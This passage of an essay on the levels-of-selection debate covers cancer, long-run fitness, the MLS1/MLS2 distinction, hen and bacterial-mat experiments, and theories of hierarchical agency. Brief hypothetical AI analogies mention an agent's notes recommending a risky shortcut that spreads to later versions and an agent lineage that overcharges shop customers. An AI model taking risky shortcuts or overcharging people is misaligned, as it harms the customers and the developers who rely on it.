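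One objection is that even weak independence is too much to demand, since physicists separate the effects of gravity and friction on a ball rolling down a hill without asking whether the two are independent. Bourrat replies that both forces act at the same level. A closer comparison would be between the friction on the whole ball and the total friction on its atoms, which no physicist would expect to vary separately. He also requires only that weak independence be logically possible. He says experiments would have to determine whether anyone could change a woodlouse's own resistance to drying without changing what it gains from the cluster.

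His realism therefore supports less than defenders of separate processes want. The woodlouse cluster is a real unit, and biologists who ignore it will miss part of the explanation. But if cluster size is limited, clusters cannot flourish in the long run while the woodlice in them die out.

### Cancer

Tumour cells can multiply for years and then kill the body they live in. Many biologists describe them as cheats, favoured by selection among cells and opposed by selection among organisms. This apparent conflict between levels again involves different periods, because the tumour's success lasts for part of one lifetime, while selection among organisms takes place over generations.

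*Multilevel Selection and Cancer* (Gardner, 2024) denies that any such conflict exists in the strict sense of Gardner's own genetical theory of multilevel selection. The argument uses reproductive value, the contribution that a class of individuals makes to the population in the distant future. Tumour cells die with the patient, except in rare transmissible cancers. All the reproductive value belongs to the germline, the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm, and none belongs to the soma, the rest of the body.

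He expresses this by applying the two-level Price equation to each class of cell and weighting the results by reproductive value. Let $\varepsilon$ be the soma's share of reproductive value, and let $B$ and $W$ stand for selection between organisms and within them. The total effect of selection is then

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,(B_{\text{germ}} + W_{\text{germ}}) + \varepsilon\,(B_{\text{soma}} + W_{\text{soma}}).$$

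A fast-growing tumour can make $W_{\text{soma}}$ large, but that term's contribution disappears as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero. If $\varepsilon$ were one in a billion, a within-body term ten thousand times as large as the germline terms would contribute only a hundred-thousandth as much as they do. Cancer can still affect evolution indirectly, since a tumour may change how well its host's germ cells do.

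In a second 2015 paper, *Levels, Time and Fitness in Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, Bourrat seems at first to disagree with this. Richard Michod, a biologist who studies how multicellular life began, had claimed that specialised body cells have zero fitness. Bourrat objects that body cells survive and that many divide. He adds that evolution by natural selection doesn't require a parent to pass any of its material to its offspring. On this way of counting, a liver cell succeeds when germ cells of the same genetic type produce a new organism, though its own line still ends with the body, as Gardner says. A tumour cell is worse off because many of its distinctive mutations arose in the body and no germ cell carries them, so those mutations have no long-run future on either way of counting.

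In *Cancer and the Levels of Selection* (2021), Okasha calls the arguments of Gardner and other critics powerful, but he thinks a presumed link between cancer and the origin of multicellular life can save the idea of a conflict between cell and organism. The biologist Leo Buss suggested one possible link when he proposed that bodies evolved partly by suppressing cell lines that multiplied at the body's expense. Another is the hypothesis that cancer is atavistic, meaning that tumour cells return to the behaviour of their single-celled ancestors. This history is disputed, but Okasha argues that if either account is true, there is good reason to treat cancer as multilevel selection even though today's tumours leave no descendants.

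Gardner's response does not discuss this argument. It deals instead with three side objections that Okasha had raised:

- Gardner's theory covers only genetic cases, so it is a doubtful basis for ruling on cancer in general. Gardner answers that he had made his claim only within that theory. Okasha thinks this makes the disagreement look verbal.
- Cancer researchers explain tumours by competition between cell lines inside the patient, and Gardner's argument would seem to imply that this is not selection. Gardner replies that it is selection, but that it adds nothing to the total for the species.
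- Most species die out without leaving daughter species, so by the same reasoning there could be no selection among their members. Gardner again accepts that there is selection and says that it has no effect on the long-run trend.

In his published reply, Okasha accuses Gardner of changing his mind, because Gardner wrote in 2015 that tumour growth could not count as selection in the strict sense of his theory. Whether or not he did, Gardner's current position is close to Okasha's. Both say that selection takes place inside the tumour and that the tumour has almost no effect on later generations. Okasha thinks people confuse a single process, in which two levels contribute to one evolutionary change, with several processes that produce different changes over different periods and may affect each other. He considers cancer a case of several processes.

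This seems right, and it limits the one-process view. Bourrat and Gardner can leave the tumour out of the long-run account of the species, but a doctor who wants to know why a drug stopped working needs the other process. Lean and Plutynski's *The Evolution of Failure* (2016) similarly treats cancer as both a by-product of selection at other levels and a target of selection at several levels. They say that how well a tumour fits the standard picture of an evolving population depends on the scale of analysis.

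In AI systems, reproductive value can depend on a developer's decision. Suppose an agent keeps notes from one task to the next, and notes that recommend a risky shortcut get copied until they fill its memory. If the developer wipes the memory before building the next version, the notes have zero reproductive value, like an ordinary tumour. If the developer trains the next version on the agent's logs, the shortcut can spread to later versions, as a transmissible cancer spreads to new hosts.

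### Is there a long-run value to measure?

The one-process view requires that long-run fitness exists and can in principle be estimated. In a fluctuating environment, long-run fitness depends on the product of offspring numbers across generations, not their average. Suppose good and bad seasons are equally likely, and type A leaves 3 offspring in a good season and 1.2 in a bad one, while type B always leaves 2. Type A has the higher average, 2.1, but over one good and one bad season it multiplies by 3 × 1.2 = 3.6, while B multiplies by 4. If both populations are large and can keep growing, B will almost certainly take over.

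The geometric mean is the right measure here. *On geometric mean fitness* (Autzen and Okasha, 2022) connects it to the long-run growth rate, $s = \mathrm{E}(\ln W)$, where $W$ is the factor by which a type multiplies in a generation. Type A has an $s$ of 0.64, and type B has 0.69. The paper replies to Takacs and Bourrat, who had treated geometric mean fitness as a special case of another measure, $r = \ln \mathrm{E}(W)$. That measure is 0.74 for A and 0.69 for B, which ranks them in the wrong order. So far this supports the one-process view, since there is a single long-run answer even though the simpler formulas do not give it.

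But Autzen and Okasha also argue that no measure of fitness is correct in every case. In small populations, the chance that a rare variant eventually takes over can be a better guide than the geometric mean. Even in a constant environment, the right measure can depend on whether crowding kills adults, kills the young or reduces births. By the usual standard, the type that scores highest on the right measure should be one that no mutant can invade once it is established. Different models need different measures to meet that standard. Bourrat could accept all this and still hold that there is one process in each case, but it is harder to hold that one formula for long-run fitness covers every case.

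The long run may also be too far away to be useful. Autzen and Okasha cite an example from the biologist Russell Lande in which one genotype is certain to dominate eventually but first has a substantial chance of being nearly extinct for a long period. An investigator who stopped watching during that period could easily misjudge which genotype would dominate.

In some environments, the growth rate $s$ has no long-run value. It converges in Autzen and Okasha's derivation because every generation draws its conditions from the same fixed set of probabilities. Suppose instead that one good season is followed by two bad ones, four good ones, eight bad ones, and so on. The proportion of good seasons so far keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds. Type A's average growth per season therefore swings between factors of about 1.6 and 2.2, and A and B keep overtaking each other forever.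 Real environments are unlikely to follow this pattern, but they needn't have fixed probabilities either. For example, an AI developer who replaces a benchmark whenever agents master it changes the conditions for the next round of selection.

Bourrat's definition avoids the problem by tying fitness to a particular environment. Long-run fitness is then well defined but hypothetical, because it describes what would happen if that environment lasted. Bourrat, with Guilhem Doulcier and Peter Takacs, also argues in *Taming Fitness* that organisms and their environments depend on each other in ways that rule out forecasting fitness over the long term. If so, long-run fitness may work well for defining selection but poorly for judging a running system.

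Long-run fitness also leaves out harm, because it measures only contribution to the later population. A tumour with no reproductive value can still kill the patient. In the shop example, the customers who paid too much do not get their money back if the agent's lineage later succeeds. This is consistent with Bourrat's argument, which is about how to describe selection. But a company that kept or discarded agents by long-run fitness alone would ignore the overcharging unless it reduced the lineage's later success.

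## The view that each level has its own fitness

The best-known defenders of the distinct-levels view are the philosophers Samir Okasha and Elliott Sober and the biologists David Sloan Wilson and Richard Michod, but their claims differ in strength. Sober and Wilson hold that selection within groups and selection between groups are separate causes, which can push a trait in opposite directions even if fitness is measured only by counting individual offspring. Okasha and Michod add that some collectives have a fitness of their own that can't be determined by counting their parts' offspring.

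### Opposed causes in one population

Sober and Wilson call a trait altruistic if selection between groups favours it and selection within groups disfavours it. Cooperation among the twenty agents fits this definition. The ten cooperators leave 34 copies, an average of 3.4, while the ten defectors leave 26, an average of 2.6. Someone might conclude from these averages that cooperators are simply the fitter individuals and that no selection opposes cooperation.

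Sober and Wilson call this the averaging fallacy, as Clarke explains in *Adaptation, multilevel selection and organismality*. The averages are correct and predict the next generation. But any cooperator in either group would leave half a copy more if it defected. Cooperators average more copies only because most of them live among other cooperators, and the averages don't show that their share will start to fall in the fourth generation.

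A one-process theorist can accept all this, since the two effects add up to a single change. Sober and Wilson also claim that the effects have separate causes, which is easy to check with software. Suppose someone deletes surplus agents at random so that each group passes on exactly ten. Group A then stops outgrowing Group B, but the share of cooperators still falls within both groups, and their overall share drops from 0.50 to 0.44. Removing one cause leaves the other working as before, which is good evidence for two mechanisms but not yet for two kinds of fitness, because both mechanisms work by changing how many copies an agent leaves.

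Sober and Wilson disagree with Andy Gardner and Alan Grafen about when a trait counts as an adaptation of the group. Sober and Wilson call a trait a group adaptation if it evolved because group selection dominated, which Clarke takes to mean that it supplied more than half of the total force of selection. By the Price method, selection between groups supplies 69% of the force on the agents in the first generation, 54% in the third and 26% in the fourth. Gardner and Grafen require that there be no selection within groups, as when the members are clones or a policing mechanism stops them from competing. Gardner later relaxed this to allow "negligible" selection within groups.

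Sober and Wilson call policing a group adaptation because it can spread only through selection between groups. Punishing cheats, for example, helps the group but leaves the punisher worse off. Gardner and Grafen find this paradoxical, because they think a group cannot have adaptations until policing is in place. Clarke points out that the paradox depends on Gardner and Grafen's own definition of group adaptation. Under Sober and Wilson's definition, group selection can be strong enough to produce policing before any policing exists.

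### Counting members or counting groups

In 1988 John Damuth and Lorraine Heisler drew the distinction between MLS1, which counts the parts a collective produces, and MLS2, which counts the new collectives. Per founding member, Group A scores 4.2 and Group B 1.8 on the MLS1 count. Their MLS2 scores depend on how new groups form:

| How new groups form | Agents passed on, A and B | New groups, A and B | Cooperators' share afterwards |
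|---|---|---|---|
| Copies split into groups of ten | 42 and 18 | 4.2 and 1.8 | 0.567 |
| Copies split into groups of three | 42 and 18 | 14 and 6 | 0.567 |
| All copies stay in one new group | 42 and 18 | 1 and 1 | 0.567 |
| One new group of ten, surplus deleted at random | 10 and 10 | 1 and 1 | 0.436 |

If the copies split into groups of a fixed size, counting members and counting groups give the same ratio between the old groups. If each old group instead founds one new group that all its copies join, Group A produces far more members but the same number of groups. Deleting the surplus members makes the counts agree again, provided the investigator counts members after the deletion. But the deletion changes the process itself and turns a gain for cooperators into a loss. How groups reproduce is therefore part of the dynamics, whatever one counts.

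Damuth and Heisler originally also distinguished MLS1 from MLS2 by the trait under selection. In MLS1 the trait belongs to the parts, such as whether an agent cooperates, while in MLS2 it belongs to the collective, such as whether a team divides its work into roles. Bourrat conceded in 2015 that the two might differ in kind on this fuller version. He was criticizing the simpler version that Okasha and Michod used, in which MLS1 and MLS2 differ only in what one counts.

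### How cells became organisms

The best argument for the distinct-levels view comes from the history of life. Animals consist of cells whose distant ancestors lived alone, so at some point groups of cells must have become organisms. Biologists call this an evolutionary transition in individuality. Other examples are the merging of simpler cells into complex ones and the rise of tightly integrated insect colonies. Wilson wrote that "the organisms of today were the groups of past ages", and anyone who thinks selection acts on organisms today has to explain how it began acting on them.

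The usual example is the volvocine green algae. Some living species are single cells, and others, such as *Volvox*, have bodies with specialised cells. Biologists use the single-celled species as a guide to what the ancestors of the others were like. Okasha divides the transition to multicellular life into three stages, which Bourrat (2023) sets out in *Multilevel selection 1, multilevel selection 2, and the Price equation*. At first, cells stay together, perhaps because predators eat fewer cells in groups, and a group's success equals the average success of its cells. Later, some cells begin to specialise and the group acquires a life cycle. Its success in leaving new groups is now distinct from its cells' success but still proportional to it. In the final stage the two are no longer proportional, and Okasha says that an MLS2 process has replaced an MLS1 process. When the philosopher Kenneth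 Waters asked whether these were two processes or two ways of modelling one, Okasha replied, "I insist that the difference is factual".

Michod explains the final stage as the export of fitness from the cells to the group. He defines fitness as viability (the ability to survive) multiplied by fertility (the ability to reproduce). If an unspecialised cell scores 0.4 on each, its fitness is 0.16. A group of two such cells, scored by averaging its cells' viability and fertility, also has a fitness of 0.16. If one cell instead specialises fully in survival (viability 1, fertility 0) and the other in reproduction (viability 0, fertility 1), each cell's own fitness is zero, but the group averages 0.5 on both and its fitness rises to 0.25. In Michod's terms, the cells have given up their fitness and the group has gained it. He adds that conflict among the cells has to be controlled. Policing can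 do this, and so can a life cycle in which each new body grows from a single cell and all its cells share the same genes.

The zeros in this calculation are the weak point. Bourrat objects that body cells do survive and divide, and argues that Michod and Okasha have confused a cell's contribution to the body's survival with the cell's own survival. Reproductive cells have to stay alive too, and if their viability were zero, the organism would have no offspring. A zero might describe how such a cell would do alone, but these cells live in a body. Bourrat compares assigning a zero on that basis to saying that a person has zero fitness because they would have died as a baby without milk.

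Okasha also thinks that requiring cell fitness to fall to zero is too strict, although Bourrat notes that Okasha offers no other criterion for when a transition is complete. The defensible part of the export idea is that specialised cells depend on each other. This dependence is a good reason to treat the organism as a unit, but it doesn't settle whether the organism's long-run fitness can differ from that of its cells.

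### Whether MLS2 contains MLS1

Bourrat (2023) argues that a collective cannot have a fitness independent of its members' fitness, except in unusual cases. He begins with the MLS2 form of the Price equation. If one knows how the members' output translates into new collectives, one can rewrite the equation's selection and transmission terms to count members instead of collectives.

For agents that split into groups of ten, the translation is division by ten. The two terms are then +0.120 and −0.053, the same values as those calculated from the member count, so the MLS2 equation contains the MLS1 equation.

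Bourrat argues from supervenience that whenever a collective consists entirely of its parts, some translation must exist between its fitness and theirs. If investigators cannot find it, they are missing information, and the two fitnesses only look incommensurable. He keeps the MLS1/MLS2 distinction as a practical tool for such cases.

His main exception is again collectives that can grow without limit. Suppose collectives of one kind always leave two new collectives, each three times the parent's size, while those of another kind leave three, each twice the parent's size. Both kinds multiply their members by six per generation. If each kind starts with one collective of ten members, after five generations both have 77,760 members, but the first kind has 32 collectives and the second has 243. The counts will keep diverging. Bourrat thinks such cases are rare, and adds that species with few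 members may die out more often, which would make the two counts converge again.

He also excludes collectives that contain something besides the parts in question. He says that comparing levels in such collectives is no more surprising than comparing two different populations. That is reasonable for algae, but it would exclude many AI systems. A team of coding agents also has a code base, tests and perhaps human reviewers. One team could win more work and found more new teams than another because it has better tests, even if their agents are identical, and counting agents would show that success but not its cause.

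Even where the argument applies, it shows only that a translation exists. A developer who must decide now which teams to copy may not know that translation, and the number of new teams may be the only figure available.

### Caged hens

*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* describes a breeding experiment with White Leghorn hens that William Muir began in 1982. Hens that share a cage often peck each other, sometimes fatally, and farmers trim their beaks to limit the damage. Muir housed the daughters of each cock together in a shared cage, and kept or rejected each family as a whole. For comparison he kept an unselected line with about the same number of breeding birds, housed one to a cage.

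Annual mortality in the selected line fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, close to the 9.1% of the hens that lived alone. Most of the improvement in survival had come by the third generation. Average survival over the year rose from 169 days to 348, the laying rate from 52 to 68 eggs per hundred hen-days, and eggs per hen housed from 91 to 237. Since survival roughly doubled and the laying rate rose by less than a third, most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer.

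Muir selected families and measured the results per hen, and the hens benefited. This is strong evidence that selecting groups can produce traits that matter only when animals live together, but weaker evidence for a conflict between levels. The figures are averages, so they cannot show whether aggressive hens did better than their cagemates. The experiment also did not compare family selection with selection of the best individual layers in the same cages. The unselected hens lived alone, so they show how low mortality could go, but not how many of them would have died in shared cages that year.

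A one-process theorist would say that Muir changed the hens' environment. Eggs in the collecting tray are not descendants, and a hen left descendants only if Muir kept her family. A bully who laid well while her sisters died therefore had low fitness over the full breeding cycle, as did her cage. Cagemates were also at least half-sisters, so similar birds were grouped together, and the cooperating agents benefit from that kind of grouping too. This account is correct, but a breeder still needs to know that the cage is the unit to select.

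### Bacterial mats

In 2014, Katrin Hammerschmidt, Paul Rainey and their colleagues published an experiment that came closer to a direct test. They used *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium that can form a floating mat in a tube of still broth. Cells in the mat produce a glue that holds them at the surface, where there is more oxygen. Mutants that live in the mat without making glue soon appear, and the mat collapses if they become common.

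The researchers selected for mats that lasted and produced new mats, and they compared two life cycles. In one, a mat had to produce cheats, which then had to found a new mat, so the cheats served as a simple version of reproductive cells. In the other, the researchers removed the cheats and started each new mat from glue-making cells.

When cheats served as founders, mats became better at producing new mats, while their cells did worse on the researchers' measure of cell fitness. The researchers called this fitness decoupling, and it did not occur when they removed the cheats. One lineage also evolved a genetic switch that made the change between the two cell types more reliable. The decoupling is what Okasha's final stage would predict, and the laboratory setting let the researchers see which life cycle produced it.

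In 2022, however, Hammerschmidt, Rainey and their colleague Caroline Rose joined Bourrat and Guilhem Doulcier in a paper rejecting the idea of fitness decoupling. They argue that the two fitnesses cannot diverge if one calculates them over equivalent periods and the distribution of collective sizes is stable. A cell's growth during one stage in a tube is only part of its success, because its descendants must also get into the next tube.

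Suppose, for example, that fast-growing cells reach a million per tube but their mats survive only half the time, while slow-growing cells reach 600,000 and their mats survive nine times in ten. Each surviving mat passes ten cells to a new tube. The fast cells grow more within a tube, but over the whole cycle they pass on an average of five cells per tube, compared with nine for the slow cells, so the slow cells and their mats both do better.

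The 2022 paper recommends studying traits and the trade-offs between them, such as the one between growing fast and making a mat that lasts. It suggests that a late and important step in a transition is a mutation that breaks such a trade-off, so that a collective can do both. This approach keeps the experiment's main result, that a life cycle can make collectives evolve in ways that cell growth alone would not favour, but drops the claim that the mats and the cells had separate long-run fitnesses. The change in interpretation carries considerable weight because the experimenters made it themselves.

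### Agents made of agents

In AI research, the distinct-levels view usually concerns goals rather than offspring. Jan Kulveit's version, which he calls hierarchical agency, describes systems in which it is useful to treat both the whole and its parts as agents, such as a company and its departments (*Hierarchical Agency*, 2024). He calls the whole a superagent and the parts subagents.

His test for an agent comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who observed that some things are easiest to predict by assuming they have beliefs and aims. "The cat is chasing the mouse" is much shorter than a physical description of the cat. By this test, a company is often an agent, but a crowd in a shopping centre usually is not.

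Kulveit thinks that researchers lack a mathematical theory of how such levels interact, and he sets three requirements for one:

- Wholes and parts should be the same type of object, so that a superagent can itself be a part of something larger.
- The theory should cover real situations, including conflicts between levels and cases where a superagent gains agency at its parts' expense.
- It should represent aims and beliefs, including aims about another level, such as a company's wish for more loyal employees.

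Existing theories meet some of these requirements. Game theory describes agents at the same level, and the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, which Kulveit leads, says it wants a "vertical game theory" to go with it. Social choice theory, which studies voting and similar methods, goes from individual preferences to a collective decision, but a decision is not an agent and has no aims concerning the voters. Markets and traders do influence each other, but in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, an interview with Filan, Kulveit objects that a model in which traders can only buy and sell leaves out too much, such as deals made outside the market.

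Kulveit's most useful example in the interview is a cult. Its members may sincerely want what the cult wants, so comparing their goals with the cult's reveals no conflict. Yet they seem to have lost some of their ability to act for themselves, and the cult has gained by it. This resembles Michod's export of fitness and has the same difficulty, because nobody has a way to measure how much agency has moved. Kulveit contrasts the cult with a well-run family, which can leave each member better able to act. He hopes the mathematics will come from active inference, a neuroscience theory that treats perception and action as ways of reducing prediction errors, but he says his group does not have that mathematics yet.

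Richard Ngo, an independent researcher formerly at OpenAI, wants a "scale-free" theory, one that would apply equally to parts of a mind, people, companies and countries. He begins with expected utility theory, in which an agent gives every outcome a score and chooses the action with the best average score. The economist John Harsanyi proved that, under plausible assumptions, a group of such agents can be an agent of the same kind only if it scores outcomes by a weighted average of its members' scores.

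Ngo objects with the example of two people who each want as much cake as possible. If the weights favour one of them, the group will give that person all the cake. If the weights are equal, the group is indifferent between every way of dividing it, so no choice of weights makes it prefer an even split. The members would do better to agree on a procedure that nobody can exploit by lying, such as letting one cut and the other choose. Ngo calls an agent built this way coalitional, and suggests that its parts might use prediction markets to form beliefs, auctions to choose actions and votes to settle values.

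The difference matters for the distinct-levels view because a weighted average makes the group's success only a sum of its members' successes, much as in MLS1. A group that uses a procedure can follow a rule, such as fairness, that no weighted average would produce. But Ngo presents this as a rough sketch. The resulting procedure may not behave as if it had consistent beliefs and goals, and if it does not, there may be no superagent whose success anyone could measure.

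A reader's review of Kulveit's essay gives a small model in which two players each act as an agent but the pair does not. Each player chooses heads, tails or the toss of a fair coin, and both choose the coin. One can explain each player's choice as the best way to avoid being outguessed. But no set of goals for the pair makes two coin tosses their single best joint choice, because some fixed choice of heads or tails for each player would always do at least as well. If both had chosen heads, one could treat the pair as an agent too.

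The opposite objection is that the parts are often not agents. A researcher commenting on the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group's announcement pointed out that a three-layer network can be described as one agent or as three agents passing messages, and that training is identical either way. The same is true of any division of the network's parameters. He meant to support the idea that a network contains many competing sets of values. But if every division is allowed, calling a piece of the network an agent is as uninformative as calling half a zebra a unit of selection. We also need evidence that the piece behaves like an agent, for example that it pursues the same end in different situations and that changing the piece alters that pursuit and little else.

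The objection is strong when applied to the components of a single model. Knowing the function of a component that retrieves documents or filters outputs is usually enough to predict what it does. Filan also doubts that human minds consist of subagents, which weakens Kulveit's analogy. The objection is much weaker against a team of coding agents, since the easiest way to predict what Monday's agent will do is to look at its task. In that example the doubtful agent is the team, because nobody could have predicted the overcharging by asking what the team wanted.

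Dennett's test also makes agency depend partly on what an observer is trying to predict. *a phylogeny of agents* considers a fully automated firm that one could describe as a market, as a system that predicts its surroundings, or as a single maximiser of some goal. It argues that the same firm can be aligned under one description and misaligned under another. Defending distinct levels with this test is therefore very different from Okasha's approach, since he insists that the difference between the levels is a matter of fact.

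## The view that the measure depends on the question asked

Someone who holds the question-relative view may be making any of three claims, each stronger than the one before:

- Once we state the level, the period and the criterion of success, the answer is a matter of fact.
- Descriptions of the same process at different levels can be equally good.
- There is no fact about the level at which selection acts, so naming one is only a convention.

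Hardly anyone in the debate denies that the question has a factual answer once the level and period are stated. Bourrat's rule about comparing fitnesses in the same environment over the same period depends on this point. The biologist Benjamin Kerr and the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argue that several descriptions can be equally good. Kenneth Waters comes closest to saying that levels are a matter of convention.

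### Two descriptions of one population

Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2002), in *Individualist and Multi-level Perspectives on Selection in Structured Populations*, consider individuals of two types, A and B, that form groups of size $n$. They leave copies of themselves, the groups dissolve, and the copies form new groups. For a group with $i$ members of type A, one can record how many copies each A leaves, $\alpha_i$, and how many each B leaves, $\beta_i$. Or one can record the group's total output, $\pi_i$, and the fraction of it that consists of As, $\phi_i$. In a mixed group, each pair of numbers determines the other:

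$$\pi_i = i\alpha_i + (n-i)\beta_i, \qquad \phi_i = \frac{i\alpha_i}{\pi_i},$$

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\phi_i \pi_i}{i}, \qquad \beta_i = \frac{(1-\phi_i)\pi_i}{n-i}.$$

In the twenty-agent example, Group A has eight cooperators that leave 4 copies each and two defectors that leave 5 each. The group leaves 42 copies in total, and the cooperators' share is 32/42, or 0.76. The second pair of formulas recovers the 4 and the 5 from that total and share. Predictions from either description also require the same information about how individuals are grouped.

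Kerr and Godfrey-Smith admit that the algebra is trivial, but they think it is useful because some facts are easier to see in one description than in the other. Two of their games show this. One is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the other, two riders on a tandem bicycle split $20 if they finish a course in time, and each can spend $1 on special shoes. Their chance of finishing in time is 0% if neither buys the shoes, 50% if one does, and 100% if both do. In the table, "helpers" are cooperators or shoe buyers.

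| | Prisoner's dilemma | Tandem bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| Helper's payoff with a non-helper, with a helper | 0, 3 | 4, 9 |
| Non-helper's payoff with a non-helper, with a helper | 1, 5 | 0, 5 |
| Pair's total with no, one or two helpers | 2, 5, 6 | 0, 9, 18 |
| Helper's share in a mixed pair | 0 | 4/9 |

In both games, helpers raise the pair's total but get less than half of it in a mixed pair, so the group figures look alike. But if each payoff is the number of copies a player leaves, and pairs form at random each generation, defectors take over in the dilemma and shoe buyers take over in the cycling game. The reason is clear from the individual figures. Whatever the partner does, a player in the dilemma gets more by not helping (1 against 0, or 5 against 3), while a cyclist gets more by buying the shoes (4 against 0, or 9 against 5). The twenty agents are like the players in the dilemma,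 so their cooperation declines under random regrouping.

Kerr and Godfrey-Smith also show that one can choose when to count. Their example is a parasitic worm whose young pass through a snail and then an ant before reaching a cow or sheep. A worm that lodges in the ant's brain dies there, but it makes the ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat the ant and the other worms inside it. In their simplified version, the snail picks up three worms at random, each worm becomes two, and one ant eats all six.

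Worms are grouped at random in the snail but not in the ant, because every worm doubles and each ant therefore contains an even number of self-sacrificing worms. An investigator who assumed random groups in the ant would wrongly predict that self-sacrificers could never spread. If groups are counted in the snail, a rare self-sacrificer gets an average of one offspring into a grazing animal, while a worm in a group without self-sacrificers gets 0.2. When self-sacrificers are common, selfish worms do better, so both types persist. The investigator can count at either stage and get this result, as long as the calculation uses the actual mix of groups at that stage.

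### When levels are fused

Kerr and Godfrey-Smith ask only how the two kinds of model are related, and expressly leave aside whether group selection is a causal force. The philosopher Robert Wilson (2003), in *Pluralism, Entwinement, and the Levels of Selection*, reads them as making a stronger claim than they do, that there is no fact about the level at which selection acts. His objections still apply to anyone who infers from the translation between the models that levels are conventional.

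He points out that different processes can share the same mathematics. Game theory, for example, applies to people, organisations and insect societies. He grants that this is a weak reply to such a detailed translation. His main objection is that both group-level numbers count individuals. A group that founds three new groups can have the same $\pi_i$ as one that triples in size, even though the larger group may pass some threshold and then do badly.

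This is a fair limit on the result, because Kerr and Godfrey-Smith fixed the size of groups in advance and dissolved them every generation. But a translation might still cover the harder case. One could add group size to each individual's circumstances, for example, and Wilson says he has no definitive argument against extending the translation.

Wilson himself proposes that levels of selection are often fused. He imagines nesting animals, some of which grow large enough to block holes against invaders. They can grow that large only in a secure nest, where the division of labour leaves more members free to forage. But large animals eat more, so nests do best with a certain proportion of them. Selection among individuals favours large bodies until the nest reaches that proportion, and selection among nests favours the same proportion. Wilson compares the two processes to winds that merge into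 a gale, and says it makes no sense to ask how much of the result comes from each.

This view is partly right. Suppose a team of coding agents finishes 10 tasks a week. A better agent alone would raise that to 12, a better review procedure alone would raise it to 13, and the two together would raise it to 25. Of the 15 extra tasks, 2 need only the better agent, 3 need only the better procedure, and 10 need both. Running the team in all four ways would test these figures, but no further experiment could divide the 10 between the agent and the team's procedure. This is the best argument that there is no fact about levels, but it concerns only how much of a change to credit to each. The team's output, and what would happen without either improvement, are still matters of fact.

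A population's structure can also limit the choice of description. In *Local Interaction, Multilevel Selection, and Evolutionary Transitions*, Godfrey-Smith (2006) argues that a multilevel description is not appropriate when individuals interact only with their neighbours and there are no separate groups, even though altruism can evolve. For example, if agents sit in a ring and each one affects the agents on either side, every agent belongs to three overlapping neighbourhoods of three, so adding up the neighbourhoods' outputs counts each agent's output three times.

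The philosopher Boucher discusses the view that several descriptions are equally good for loosely grouped populations but not for superorganisms, such as tightly integrated insect colonies. He thinks such limited pluralism is unstable and argues that one must accept either realism or pluralism for all populations. But if having two good descriptions depends on how a population is organised, we should expect some populations to have two and others only one.

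### Waters and Okasha

Okasha opens his 2006 book on the levels of selection by claiming that the Price equation reveals the fundamentals of all selection. Waters (2010), in *Okasha's Unintended Argument for Toolbox Theorizing*, replies that the rest of the book supports the opposite view. At critical points, Okasha weighs advantages and disadvantages, and this leads him to prefer the Price method in some cases and contextual analysis in others, and likewise to vary between MLS1 and MLS2. Waters adds that the Price equation is a family of equations that divide up the causes differently, and none of them is uniquely correct. He recommends treating evolutionary theory as a toolbox.

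In Okasha's *Reply to Sober and Waters* (2010), he says that he agrees with many of their points.

Waters is right about the algebra, since the cooperators' gain can be divided correctly in two different ways. That doesn't make every division acceptable, because a method can assume a mechanism that the population lacks, as Thies and Watson showed. Okasha, quoted earlier, calls the difference between MLS1 and MLS2 factual, and there is a fact about whether a group founded three new groups or one large one. Whether an investigator should count groups or individuals is a separate question, on which the toolbox view is more convincing.

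Elisabeth Lloyd and her colleagues criticise Waters over a similar dispute about genes. Waters holds that models which assign fitness to genes and multilevel models can describe the causes differently, and that both draw on information from several levels. Lloyd and her colleagues accept only the point about information, and argue that we must also ask where the information came from, which is an empirical question. In the example of the twenty agents, nobody could discover that a cooperator leaves 4 copies in Group A and 1 in Group B without first sorting the agents into groups. The individual description therefore relies on facts about groups, even though it assigns fitness only to individuals.

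### Measures that change with the research question

In *Measured, modeled, and causal conceptions of fitness*, the philosopher Marshall Abrams explains how a measure can depend on what a researcher wants to know without becoming subjective. He distinguishes the numbers researchers calculate from what those numbers estimate. Statistical type fitness is calculated from records of actual individuals, for example as the average number of offspring of those with a certain trait. Parametric type fitness is an underlying property of the type in its population and environment, which researchers usually can't measure directly. One study he discusses used how many children individual women had in their lifetimes to estimate how selection acts on height and cholesterol.

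On this account, the research question determines which underlying fitness is relevant. The choice of statistic also depends on practical constraints, such as the available data and how confident the researchers need to be. If half the records burned, the researchers might have to use a different statistic, but selection on height would be the same. Similarly, a company might want to know whether caching agents are fitter than others over a month, but have logs for only three weeks. Two methods of estimating the missing week could give different estimates of the same quantity. If the company asks about a year instead, the quantity is different, so the ranking could reverse without contradiction.

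Abrams says his arguments are not conclusive. They assume that a type has definite probabilities in its environment, which is doubtful if the environment keeps changing in new ways. But they show that choosing what to measure is different from choosing the result.

Grant Ramsey, in *Much Ado About 'N'othing*, separates absolute fitness, which concerns a type's own growth, from relative fitness, which also depends on the rest of the population. If someone adds one penny and one dime every day to a jar that starts with 90 pennies and 10 dimes, both kinds of coin grow in number at the same rate, but the dimes' share rises from 10% to about 17% in ten days. A version of a coding agent could likewise make up a smaller share of an archive because the developers added other versions, even if it leaves as many descendants as before.

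### Is the firm an agent, and is it aligned?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that whether something is an agent depends on a reference frame, by which they mean a set of prior commitments. They start from a standard account with four conditions and argue that each one needs such a commitment:

- An agent has a boundary. For a learning program that uses a neural network, one could draw the boundary around the whole network or only its last few layers, and this can change which behaviour counts as optimal.
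- It is the source of its own actions. Whether a causal model identifies an agent can depend on which variables the modeller includes.
- It has a goal. One could say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees has the goal of setting the temperature to 20, so we need some principle for excluding trivial goals.
- It adapts. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if only a change in the rule does.

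They describe these choices as arbitrary. That could mean that the system alone doesn't determine the frame, or that no frame is better than another. Their examples support only the first, weaker reading. They leave open how to choose a frame, but suggest that predictive or explanatory power might be a guide. By that standard, crediting the broken thermostat with a goal is a poor choice, because "it is stuck" predicts the same behaviour more simply.

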